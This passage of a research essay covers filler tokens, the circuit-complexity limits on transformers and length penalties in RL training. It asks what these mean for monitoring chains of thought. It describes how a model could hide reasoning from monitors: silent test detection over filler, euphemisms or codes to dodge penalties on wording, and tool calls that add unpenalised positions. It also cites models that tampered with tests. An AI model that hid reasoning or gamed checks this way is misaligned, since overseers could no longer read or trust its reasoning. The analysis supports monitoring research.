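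Training sometimes misses solutions that exist. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine 128 elements of a mathematical group without a chain of thought. A highly parallel method can solve this problem completely, but training did not find it, and the models reached only 25 per cent accuracy. In Pfau and colleagues' experiments, the models without dots were also less stable in training, and the researchers had to change two settings for them. They did not search for the best settings for the models with or without dots.

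This distinction may not matter much for predicting what real models will do. A monitor has just as little to read when a model uses dots because they make a solution easier to learn. The distinction matters more for safety arguments that rely on a proof that certain reasoning has to appear in the text. Such a proof has to establish what a model cannot compute, and a failed training run doesn't establish that. Pfau and colleagues do use complexity theory to set one firm limit, which is that a reasonable number of dots cannot take a transformer beyond the class of highly parallel problems known as TC0.

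### Two conditions for large models

Pfau and colleagues expected large language models to start using filler tokens if two conditions held. Problems that a model can split across tokens and solve in parallel had to be common enough in natural language, and the training text had to include solutions whose parts don't depend on one another.

The first condition seems easy to meet, because language models often compare several candidates or look up a few unrelated facts, and both tasks split into independent parts. It is less clear whether such tasks are large enough to need extra positions, since Pfau and colleagues' models gained nothing from dots on short lists.

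The second condition looked much harder to meet in 2024, because most written reasoning proceeds step by step. Partly for this reason, London and Kanade thought the danger of deceptive reasoning over pause tokens was limited. A later blog post, *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, raises the same doubt about reinforcement learning. The small models needed hand-tuned examples and custom information about position, and even then learned to use the dots for only one problem, so it would be surprising if a large model learned a general method by accident. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer also gives the dots no targets of their own, though Baherwani and colleagues have since trained a model to generate its own filler.

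But the two large models that Brauer and colleagues tested benefit from dots without special training to use filler. Either ordinary training supplies enough suitable examples after all, or large models can learn to use empty positions in a way that a four-layer model trained on a single problem could not.

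## The theory, 2023 to 2025: filler widens a computation but does not lengthen it

Pfau and colleagues' small transformers learned to solve 3SUM using a row of dots as filler, but we can't infer from that experiment which other problems filler could help with. Complexity theory gives part of the answer by describing what a transformer could compute with the best possible parameters, whether or not training would find them. By May 2025, theorists had proved that a slightly idealised transformer with a row of blanks after its input can solve exactly the problems in TC0, a class of highly parallel problems. Almost all theorists believe that a transformer can solve many more problems if it writes out its steps, but nobody has proved it.

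### Circuits with a fixed number of levels

Theorists describe parallel computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit passes a string of zeros and ones through gates, and each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth corresponds to the time a computation takes and size to the amount of hardware it needs.

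Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for every length *n*. Circuit size can grow with *n*, and it is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The circuits in all three classes below have polynomial size.

| Class | Gates | Depth as the input grows | A problem in the class |
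|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Does the string contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates | Fixed | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows in proportion to log *n* | What order are five objects in after *n* shuffles? |

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, which lets it count. Circuits in AC0 can't count well enough to solve parity, the problem in the second row, but threshold gates solve it in two levels. For the string 10110, the first-level gates check whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five, and they output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The second level alternately adds and subtracts these outputs: 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

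NC1 allows circuits to get slightly deeper as the input grows, adding a fixed number of levels each time the input doubles in length. NC1 circuits can do everything TC0 circuits can, but nobody knows whether they can do more.

### Why blanks keep a transformer inside TC0

To find the limit of what filler can do, theorists build a circuit that computes the same thing as the transformer. They assume that the model stores each number in a few bits, proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. For a text of a million tokens, that might mean 20 bits. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can multiply or divide two such numbers.

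Attention is harder because it adds values from every position in the text. Adding *n* numbers in pairs would take about log *n* rounds. Threshold gates instead take all their inputs at once, and a fixed-depth circuit of these gates can add the whole list.

Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels in the circuit. If that number were 50, a 60-layer model would become a circuit of depth 3,000, whether the input was a hundred tokens long or a million.

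Each blank adds a position, and the circuit needs more gates for each position. If a question has *n* tokens and *n*² blanks follow it, attention compares roughly *n*² positions with one another, which takes about *n*⁴ comparisons. The circuit is much larger, but its size is still polynomial in *n* and its depth is still fixed. The same is true for *n*³ or *n*¹⁰ blanks, so the model stays in TC0.

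This argument does not apply if the number of blanks is exponential. With 2ⁿ blanks, the model could in principle compare an n-bit question with every possible question of that length, as in a lookup table. Even a 50-bit question would take about a quadrillion blanks.

The limit doesn't depend much on how precisely the model calculates. London and Kanade recount that theorists first proved it for ordinary attention and numbers with about log *n* bits, and that a later proof covers numbers with polynomially many bits.

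### A thousand blanks for ten digits

The upper bound left open how much of TC0 a transformer with filler tokens could solve. Pfau and colleagues could not establish whether it could solve every problem in even the smaller class AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it can solve every problem in TC0.

The proof uses logical formulas in place of circuits. The variables in a formula stand for positions in the input. A formula can express that a position holds a certain symbol, that one position comes before another, or that a statement is true for some position, for every position or for most pairs of positions. Theorists had known since 1990 that such formulas express exactly the problems in TC0, as long as a single recipe generates the circuits for all input lengths. The proof therefore only has to show that a transformer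 with blanks can evaluate any such formula.

If the formula has *k* variables and the input has *n* positions, there are *n*ᵏ ways to assign positions to the variables. Merrill and Sabharwal use one blank for each assignment. Suppose the input is a list of ten digits and the question is whether any three of them, at different positions, add up to a number ending in 0. The formula needs three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, so it needs 10³ = 1,000 blanks, numbered from 000 to 999. Blank 247 stands for *x* = 2, *y* = 4 and *z* = 7, and a 0 in a blank's number stands for position 10.

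The model then evaluates the formula one part at a time, starting with the innermost:

1. Every blank attends to the three digits at its own positions. If blank 247 finds 8, 5 and 7, their sum is 20, so it stores "true". Blanks whose positions repeat or are out of order store "false".
2. Every blank then checks whether some value of *z* works. Blank 247 attends to the ten blanks from 240 to 249, which have the same *x* and *y*, and averages their results. One "true" among the ten gives an average of 0.1, and anything above 0.05 counts as a yes.
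3. The model does the same for *y* and then for *x*, after which every blank holds the final answer.

To check whether a statement holds for every position, the model uses a cutoff of 0.95 instead of 0.05. To check whether it holds for most pairs of positions, the model averages over 100 blanks and uses a cutoff of 0.5.

The number of layers depends only on how deeply the parts of the formula are nested, so it stays the same for a longer list. The number of blanks grows quickly, from 8,000 for a list of 20 digits to a million for a list of 100. This is far more than 3SUM requires, since the pairwise method needs only 45 blanks for a list of ten. Merrill and Sabharwal designed the construction to work for every problem in TC0, so it gives little indication of how many dots a real model would need for any one of them.

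They also proved that blanks can make up for the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Suppose a model without this rule has 60 layers and reads a 50-token question. A model with the rule can do the same computation if it has 60 × 50 = 3,000 blanks. The blanks form 60 blocks, each as long as the question. In each layer, a block attends to the whole block before it, so each of its positions can draw on the entire question.

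The transformers in these proofs attend only to the highest-scoring positions, splitting attention equally between ties, whereas real transformers give every position some weight. A real model can approximate this by exaggerating the differences between scores, but for any fixed amount of exaggeration, the approximation fails once the text is long enough. A second difference is that Merrill and Sabharwal let each part of a layer select the entries it needs from the residual stream before the usual rescaling. The results on what blanks can achieve rely on these assumptions, but the upper bound does not, so it applies more directly to ordinary transformers.

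### Where blanks provably help

It doesn't follow that blanks increase what a transformer can do, because the same model might be able to solve every problem in TC0 without them. London and Kanade proved that blanks do increase what a transformer can do if it uses the same number of bits for its calculations however long the text is. This case is relevant to real systems because developers often store a model's numbers with few bits to save memory, a practice known as quantization.

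The construction assigns a separate blank to each gate and each wire of a circuit. The positional encodings, which are vectors that mark each token's position, also contain the wiring diagram. Two transformer layers compute one level of the circuit. In the first, each wire's blank copies the value of the gate where the wire starts. In the second, each gate's blank adds up the values from the incoming wires and computes the gate's output. With polynomially many blanks, a fixed-precision transformer can solve exactly the problems in AC0. If the number of bits of precision can grow with log *n*, the same approach gives TC0.

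The proof that blanks let fixed-precision models solve more problems compares circuit sizes. Without blanks, the model has only *n* positions, and a circuit no larger than some fixed power of *n*, say *n*³, can reproduce everything it does. Some problems in AC0 need larger circuits, perhaps of size *n*⁴, so the model can't solve them. Blanks remove this limit because their number can be any power of *n*.

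This proof allows a different set of parameters for each input length. When London and Kanade require one procedure to generate all the parameters, their result covers only models with a given number of layers, and it needs a number of blanks that grows faster than any polynomial, such as 2 to the power (log *n*)². For an input of 1,024 tokens, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ blanks, far too many to use in practice.

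London and Kanade also proved that blanks can't replace layers in fixed-precision models. For any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can solve problems the smaller model can't, even if both have polynomially many blanks. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

Their model is also idealised. Its vectors get longer in proportion to log *n* as the input grows, and any number that becomes too large stays at the maximum value. If such numbers wrapped around to the other end of the range instead, the exact match with AC0 would no longer hold. Quantization also matters less if it affects only the parameters. As long as the values the model computes keep about log *n* bits and the feed-forward layers can still apply exact cutoffs, the model can reach TC0.

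The parity experiment described earlier suggests a more modest benefit. With the causal mask, only the models with pauses could handle strings of 100 digits. But London and Kanade also trained models with neither pauses nor the mask, and these were almost perfect on strings of up to about 200 digits. Much of the benefit of pauses therefore seems to come from positions that can attend to the whole string, although pauses helped more than removing the mask did.

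The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models with pauses had training targets that they could compute in parallel. A model with the mask and no pauses can't count digits it hasn't reached, so its targets were the parity of the string up to each digit, and each target depends on the one before. The theorems also don't predict that a model without pauses must fail at parity, since a circuit for parity needs only about as many gates as there are digits. The pauses probably made a solution easier to learn.

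### Five objects and a long list of shuffles

A row of blanks amounts to a chain of thought in which the model can write only one symbol. A model that can choose what to write can do much more. Earlier work that London and Kanade cite proves that transformers with polynomially many written tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

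Shuffling five objects shows the difference. Suppose the objects start in the order ABCDE and are shuffled several times. Each shuffle is a permutation, a rule for rearranging the objects, and the task is to find their final order.

| Shuffle | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BACDE |
| Move the first to the end | ACDEB |
| Swap the first two | CADEB |
| Move the first to the end | ADEBC |

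The model needs only the previous line and the next shuffle to write each line. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so each order could have its own token. A list of a million shuffles needs a million written tokens, but no more layers than a list of four.

A model with blanks can combine shuffles without knowing the order they apply to, even though it can't write down the order after one shuffle before starting on the next. Shuffles 1 and 2 together have the same effect as some single shuffle, and so do shuffles 3 and 4. The model can merge all such pairs at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and continue until one shuffle is left. Each round halves the number of shuffles, so a list of 1,000 takes ten rounds and a list of a million takes 20.

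The number of rounds grows with the list, but the number of layers is fixed, so the model would need a shortcut to handle every length. With only two objects, it can simply count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. This is the parity problem, which is in TC0. More complicated shortcuts within TC0 exist for three and four objects, but nobody has found one for five.

There is good reason to doubt that a transformer with polynomially many blanks can work out the final order of five objects after a list of permutations, for lists of every length. In the 1980s, David Mix Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into such a list, and a TC0 circuit can do the translation. A transformer that could work out the final order could therefore solve every problem in NC1, which would make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Most theorists believe that they are different.

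### An open question in December 2026

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open, even though AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* called the underlying difficulty a central open problem. At the time, nobody could name a specific problem and prove that threshold circuits of every fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to solve it. A proof that the shuffling problem lies outside TC0 would be such a result.

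The closest results that autumn concern weaker circuits. An OpenAI paper broke a four-decade-old barrier for circuits with three levels of AND and OR gates, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) followed with stronger bounds. These circuits have no threshold gates, so the results don't apply to TC0. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results as of October 7, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. None of its headings mentions TC0 and NC1.

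In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the statement that P differs from NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that one reason P versus NP is so hard is that a proof that they differ would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of weights in a neural network. Proving that blanks can't solve the shuffling problem is difficult for a similar reason, though the range of methods to rule out is smaller.

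So the claim that written reasoning can do more than filler also depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 is smaller than P. I think it's unlikely that they are equal, because then every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time would have a solution of fixed depth.

The same gap prevents theorists from proving that blanks help at all when a model's numbers can have about log *n* bits. London and Kanade proved a strict gain only for fixed precision. The best known lower bounds for TC0 are only slightly above *n* wires, but simulating attention between all pairs of tokens already takes about *n*² wires. Pfau and colleagues' conjecture that transformers can't solve 3SUM without dots is hard to prove for the same reason. 3SUM is in TC0, so proving the conjecture for models with this precision would also prove that blanks help them.

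### Repeating the layers

Looping a block of layers does make the computation deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of loops grows in proportion to log *n*, a transformer with polynomially many blanks can solve every problem in NC1 and more, including whether a route connects two points in a network. With a blank for every combination of start, midpoint and end, the model can find routes of up to two steps in one round, then join them into routes of up to four, then eight. A network of 1,000 points needs about ten rounds. If the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of log *n*, the model can solve every problem in NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve efficiently. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P, in which case the model still can't solve everything that written reasoning can. A model that always loops its layers four times gets no such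 benefit in theory, because its depth is still fixed, though it can carry out longer computations in practice.

### What the theorems mean for a model of fixed size

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a monitor deals with problems of ordinary size. A problem that is formally out of reach can still be easy for a deep model at every realistic length. London and Kanade mention an earlier proof that transformers can handle this kind of problem if their depth grows with log *n*. Suppose a 60-layer model needs two layers for each round of merging shuffles. It could then fit 30 rounds, enough for about a billion shuffles, far more than anyone would put in a prompt. It might not even need filler, because the positions of the shuffles themselves could hold the merged results.

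On other problems, a model would run out of layers much sooner. If it has to follow a program in which each step depends on the last and the steps can't be merged in advance, 60 layers might cover a few dozen steps at most. The theorems don't give that number for any particular model, so researchers have to measure it by testing what models can do without written reasoning.

The TC0 limit also gives little reassurance about what a model might compute over filler, because TC0 includes counting, comparing many candidates and weighing large amounts of evidence. A model that looked for a hundred small signs that it was being tested, and changed its behaviour if it found enough of them, would need little more than a threshold gate. London and Kanade play down the risk of deceptive reasoning because pause tokens help with only a restricted class of problems, but that class includes this kind of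 test detection.

The theorems also don't show whether training would find any of these solutions. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the parameters themselves to make their construction work. London and Kanade build the wiring diagram into the positional encodings, and their two-layer models needed extra targets to learn parity, even though a two-level circuit for it can be written in a few lines. They leave open whether training can use all the power that blanks provide in theory.

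## 2025: Training begins to charge for length while monitors come to rely on the text

The theorems limit what a transformer can do with filler, but they don't show whether a developer's training would ever reward a model for using it. This became a practical question in 2025. Developers had begun to train models to reason briefly, and in July researchers from several leading AI companies argued that the reasoning text was worth protecting as a safety measure.

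### Why developers charge for tokens

Without a length penalty, reasoning tends to grow even where it doesn't help. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, found that the model's responses to simple questions kept getting longer even when it had answered those questions correctly at its first attempt. With a maximum of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, responses were nearly twice as long but earned little extra reward.

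The developer pays for all these tokens. Arora and Zanette point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) that even a large technology company may have to run such a model at a loss to match a competitor.

An early commercial remedy came in January 2025 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describes a reward that compares several responses to the same question:

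length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5 on top of their reward for being correct. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short, because otherwise the model could earn more reward by guessing quickly.

### A penalty relative to other correct answers

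Arora and Zanette published a similar method the following month. Their formula shows most clearly what a penalty does to an individual answer:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To find *z*, take the length of the response, subtract the average length of the correct responses to the same question, and divide by their standard deviation, which measures how widely those lengths vary. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses α, the strength of the penalty, from 0 up to but not including 1. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a blog post from 2026, uses the formula with α = 0.4, which gives these rewards:

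| Response | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, one standard deviation short | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct, average length | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct, one standard deviation long | +1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | any | any | 0 |

Even an extremely long correct answer earns more than 0.6, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. But the model can raise its expected reward by giving up some accuracy for shorter answers. If it is right 90 per cent of the time at average length, its expected reward is 0.72. If its answers are one standard deviation shorter, it earns the same with an accuracy of only 81 per cent.

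The average comes from the model's own current responses, so it falls as they get shorter. The model's shorter correct answers therefore still receive more reward than its longer ones, and the pressure to be brief continues at any length.

The penalty for an extra token also depends on the question. Suppose the correct answers to an easy question have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and those to a hard one 2,000. Adding 100 tokens to an answer of average length then lowers the reward by 0.09 on the easy question and 0.005 on the hard one. Arora and Zanette intended this, to keep long reasoning where a problem needs it. Their training cut the tokens used by a 7-billion-parameter model by about half on GSM8K but only 16 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

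A developer can penalize length more heavily by raising α. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests values up to 1.0, at which a correct answer far longer than the average receives almost no reward.

### Targets and cut-offs

Other methods give the model a number of tokens to aim for. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) ends each training question with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. A correct answer earns 1, and the model loses 0.0003 for every token above or below the target.

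This version, L1-Exact, directly encourages padding. If a problem takes 600 tokens and the target is 3,600, stopping at 600 lowers the reward by 0.9, nearly the whole reward for a correct answer. Aggarwal and Welleck note that the model has an incentive to reach the target even if fewer tokens would do. Filler such as a row of dots would count towards the target as much as a second check of the working.

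Their other version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling. A correct answer earns 0.5 if its length equals the ceiling, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports training a model from the South Korean company Naver for about 300 steps with the exact target and then about 100 with the ceiling. The limits in the instructions ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

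Truncation can shorten responses without a formula for length. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off each response at a fixed limit before grading it, so an answer that came after the limit got no reward. They lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. On four mathematics benchmarks, the average response of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, with no loss of accuracy. The average is above the final limit because the limit applied only in training, and the model still wrote at length on hard problems. Responses from QwQ-32B, a larger model, became about half as long, and its accuracy fell by 3 points.

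Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that when truncation hurts accuracy, the training procedure causes the problem. The optimiser learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. At the start of training, all 16 attempts received no reward on about half of the questions, often because they all exceeded the length limit. The researchers discarded questions on which all attempts received the same reward and made two changes to the optimiser. Plain truncation then shortened responses by more than 70 per cent without lowering accuracy.

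Some penalties apply only to very long responses. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tests a penalty on correct answers that is zero up to 12,000 tokens and then rises steadily to 1 at 14,000. The paper lists the models Kimi, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 and the training recipe DAPO as using length penalties. GLM-4.1V and Qwen3 instead used interruptions, where software stops the reasoning at some point and makes the model answer.

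These differences matter for filler because only some of the methods penalize every token. The table shows how the reward for a correct answer changes if the model adds 100 dots that don't improve its accuracy.

| Method | Effect of 100 extra dots |
|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | Costs 0.09 or 0.005 in the two examples above |
| L1-Exact | Costs 0.03 above the target, earns 0.03 below it |
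| ThinkPrune and DLER | Costs nothing within the limit, everything if the answer crosses it |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | Costs nothing up to 12,000 tokens, then 0.05 |

Under truncation, a model that needs 600 tokens and has a limit of 2,000 could add 1,400 tokens of either dots or words without penalty. Truncation therefore creates little incentive to replace words with dots unless the limit is tight.

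*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a July 2025 survey by Zhu and Li, listed nearly 40 methods of training models to reason more briefly or to skip reasoning when a question doesn't need it. Researchers tested many of them on small open-weight models. The reports on Kimi and HyperCLOVA X show that companies also used length penalties on their own products. The largest American developers have mostly not published the formulas they use, though they also have an incentive to save tokens.

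### Why the steps should be there to read

While these methods spread, safety researchers were arguing for monitoring models' written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the best-known statement of this argument, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggest that if an automated monitor flags a response, the developer can block it, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. The paper's 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

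Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect incriminating reasoning to appear in the text. The first is necessity, because a transformer has to use the text as working memory when a task is hard enough. The second is propensity, because models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Models that cheat in tests have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but nobody knows how much of this comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

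The argument from necessity has three premises. The task must need a long chain of dependent steps, the architecture must force that chain through the text, and people must be able to understand what the model writes. The last premise depends on training. Korbak and colleagues expect it to hold by default because a model learns from human text before it learns to reason, but note that a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings.

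They acknowledge limits to their argument. When a task requires written reasoning, some of that reasoning must appear in the text, but the part that appears may be harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. The worst harms may not require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. As models become able to do more in a single forward pass, fewer tasks will require written steps. A model with information about the monitor may also disguise its reasoning. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a monitor can still catch some misbehaviour, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

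Filler can enlarge the set of tasks that a model can do without written steps, but it doesn't refute the argument from necessity, because dots add almost no depth. On those tasks, a monitor depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning, and a length penalty discourages that habit. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that penalizing the length of a chain of thought might lead a model to skip important steps.

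A model could also do some of the hidden work while writing a long, readable chain of thought. As it writes out the steps of a complicated program, it could detect whether it is being tested without writing that down, which is the kind of parallel task that TC0 includes.

Substantial evidence already showed that monitors benefit from the text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors at OpenAI that saw only a model's chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. In one example, a model faced a coding task that it could complete only by tampering with the tests, and it wrote that changing how the program measured time was arguably cheating. Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitoring to become less effective.

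The evidence is mixed on whether shorter reasoning is harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing a small model longer responses in training made its reasoning harder to monitor in most of the subjects tested.

### Dots against words at the same price

The following derivation uses the reward formula to estimate roughly whether a length penalty would lead a model to replace its reasoning with dots. The numbers are invented, not measured in an experiment.

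Suppose a model can answer a question immediately, after writing 100 dots, or after writing 100 tokens of ordinary reasoning. Its expected reward is the probability that its answer is correct multiplied by the share of the reward left after the length penalty.

| Response | Chance of being correct | Share of reward kept | Expected reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate answer | 40% | 95% | 0.380 |
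| 100 dots | 46% | 85% | 0.391 |
| 100 words | 65% | 85% | 0.553 |

The dots are slightly better than answering at once, so a length penalty doesn't rule out filler. But the words improve accuracy far more for the same penalty. If these were the model's only options, training should lead it to write the words.

The shares in the table match Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 0.4 if correct answers to the question average 136 tokens, with a standard deviation of 70. With those figures fixed, dots earn less reward than an immediate answer once α passes about 0.5, while words earn more at every α the formula allows. A stronger penalty therefore removes the advantage of dots but not of words, because dots add less accuracy per token.

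A shorter passage of written reasoning could also replace the dots. Under the same assumptions, a response with 50 tokens keeps 91 per cent of its reward, so 50 tokens of reasoning would earn more reward than 100 dots if they raised accuracy from 40 per cent to just above 43 per cent.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives that, under a fixed penalty per token, the best length is the one at which the accuracy gained from one more token equals the penalty. At 0.0003 per token, the figure L1 uses for missing its target length, 100 dots would have to raise accuracy by at least 3 percentage points to be worth writing. If 100 words would raise it by 25 points, a model that wrote dots that only just met this threshold would give up 22 points of accuracy for the same penalty.

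Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce a strategy until the model has used it. A model that reasons in sentences will produce some shorter and some longer chains, and the optimiser can favour the shorter ones that still reach the right answer. But the model will almost never produce a row of dots by chance. It also can't easily switch to dots gradually, because removing half of the steps from a serial calculation usually makes the answer worse long before dots have replaced the other half.

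Stock phrases such as "Let me think about this carefully" are a more likely starting point. Models already write them, they contain no information about the problem, and each of their tokens provides the same extra width as a dot. Training with a length penalty would remove these phrases except where they improve the answer enough to outweigh the penalty. A monitor would probably mistake the remaining ones for a harmless mannerism.

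### When filler would win

The comparison depends on words raising accuracy more than dots do, which they may not on a task that is parallel enough. If 100 words raise accuracy only to 46 per cent, the same as the dots, the two options give the same reward unless the model needs fewer dots, in which case the dots give more. Writing out a comparison of 30 candidates might take 100 tokens, while silent processing might need only one dot per candidate. Thirty dots would keep 93 per cent of the reward, giving 0.428, against 0.391 for the words. The difference is small, and the model still has to learn the parallel method, which Pfau and colleagues found hard to teach with dots alone.

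Filler could also earn a higher reward than written reasoning if training penalises the content of the reasoning as well as its length. Suppose a grader deducts 0.2 whenever the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, and the model can't use the shortcut in writing without mentioning it. The expected reward for 100 words drops from 0.553 to 0.353, below the 0.391 for dots. In this example, any deduction above about 0.16 gives dots the higher expected reward.

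A model could also avoid the deduction by using euphemisms instead of dots. Euphemisms would still let it write down its intermediate results, so it could earn the full 0.553. Penalties on wording should therefore produce euphemisms and codes first, and filler mainly where the model can do the hidden part of the reasoning in parallel. A comment under the blog post *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes a model that was trained with a penalty on certain names. The model replaced them with nicknames or filler tokens, and some of the replacements contributed to its reasoning.

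Developers can create this kind of pressure without grading the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make its reasoning look safe too.

Other rules about form discourage the use of dots as filler. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* combines a reward for length with a penalty for repetition, which would apply to a row of identical dots. A developer who worries about filler could easily add such a penalty, but it could miss a varied string of stock phrases.

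The remaining case is filler that someone else puts in the prompt. Arora and Zanette's formula counts only the tokens in the response, so it does not penalise these dots. Prefill also processes them quickly. In the example, 100 dots in the prompt followed by an immediate answer would earn 46 per cent of 0.95, or 0.437. That is more than the model would earn by writing the dots itself, but less than the 0.553 it would earn by writing 100 words.

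A stricter penalty narrows this gap. With α = 0.9, the reward is 0.408 with dots in the prompt and 0.431 with written words. If the words raised accuracy to only 60 per cent instead of 65, their reward would be 0.398, lower than for the dots. A developer who wants short responses could then add filler to every prompt and train the model to answer with few or no written steps. The developer would have to choose this, since a model can't add dots to its own prompt.

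An agent comes closer to having that choice because it can call a tool, such as a program that opens a file, and the tool's output enters the context as text the model didn't write. If the penalty counts only generated tokens, a short command that returns a long, irrelevant file would add hundreds of unpenalized positions after the question. A monitor could still see the call but might not flag it, since it only opens a file.

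### Shorthand is a different problem

A length penalty has a much more direct effect on the style of written reasoning. To add four numbers, a model might write a full sentence for each step or only the running totals, such as "17 42 58 91". Writing only the totals saves most of the tokens and keeps all the intermediate results. If 30 tokens of this shorthand gave 64 per cent accuracy in the earlier example, the reward would be 0.594, higher than for any other option in that example.

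Shorthand keeps the serial depth that filler dots lack, so a model penalized only for length should usually turn to shorthand once it has cut repetition and unnecessary checks. The text in ThinkPrune hadn't reached the shorthand stage. Hesitation became rarer, but the reasoning was still ordinary, readable prose.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the text, from coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. Shorthand lowers legibility but can leave coverage intact, so a more capable monitor, or one that has seen many examples, may still be able to follow it. Filler lowers coverage, and a monitor cannot recover the missing reasoning by reading the text more skillfully.

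A strange-looking string could carry information that the model uses, or it could be filler that provides only extra token positions. An experimenter can test this by replacing the string with a row of dots of the same length and having the model answer. If accuracy holds up, the model needed at most the extra positions, and removing the dots shows whether it needed even those. If accuracy falls, the string probably carried information that the model used, although unfamiliar dots can also lower accuracy by disrupting the model's processing.

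## December 2025 to 2026: Frontier models gain from filler without being trained to

In December 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found that filler improved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time, which had no known training in using it. The model solved 45 per cent of a set of easy competition maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51 per cent when a count from 1 to 300 came before the answer. In tests in 2026, models from several other companies also improved, but many models gained nothing and some did worse.

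### Counting to 300 before the answer

Greenblatt needed problems whose answers the models hadn't memorised. On the usual competition benchmarks, Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90 per cent without reasoning and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 other problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest from little-known Hungarian contests. A second set contains computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99.

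Each prompt contained ten solved examples, then the problem, then a line of filler that counted up to some number. Greenblatt instructed the model to reply with only the answer. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the response with "Answer:" so that the model couldn't write out its reasoning first. Other models don't allow this, so Greenblatt put the word at the end of the user's message instead.

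Greenblatt compared the results problem by problem. A model mostly solves the same problems with and without filler, so this paired test can detect a smaller effect than comparing two separate averages. If filler made no difference, a gain as large as Opus 4.5's on the competition problems would occur about four times in ten million.

| Count up to | Competition problems | Generated arithmetic |
|---:|---:|---:|
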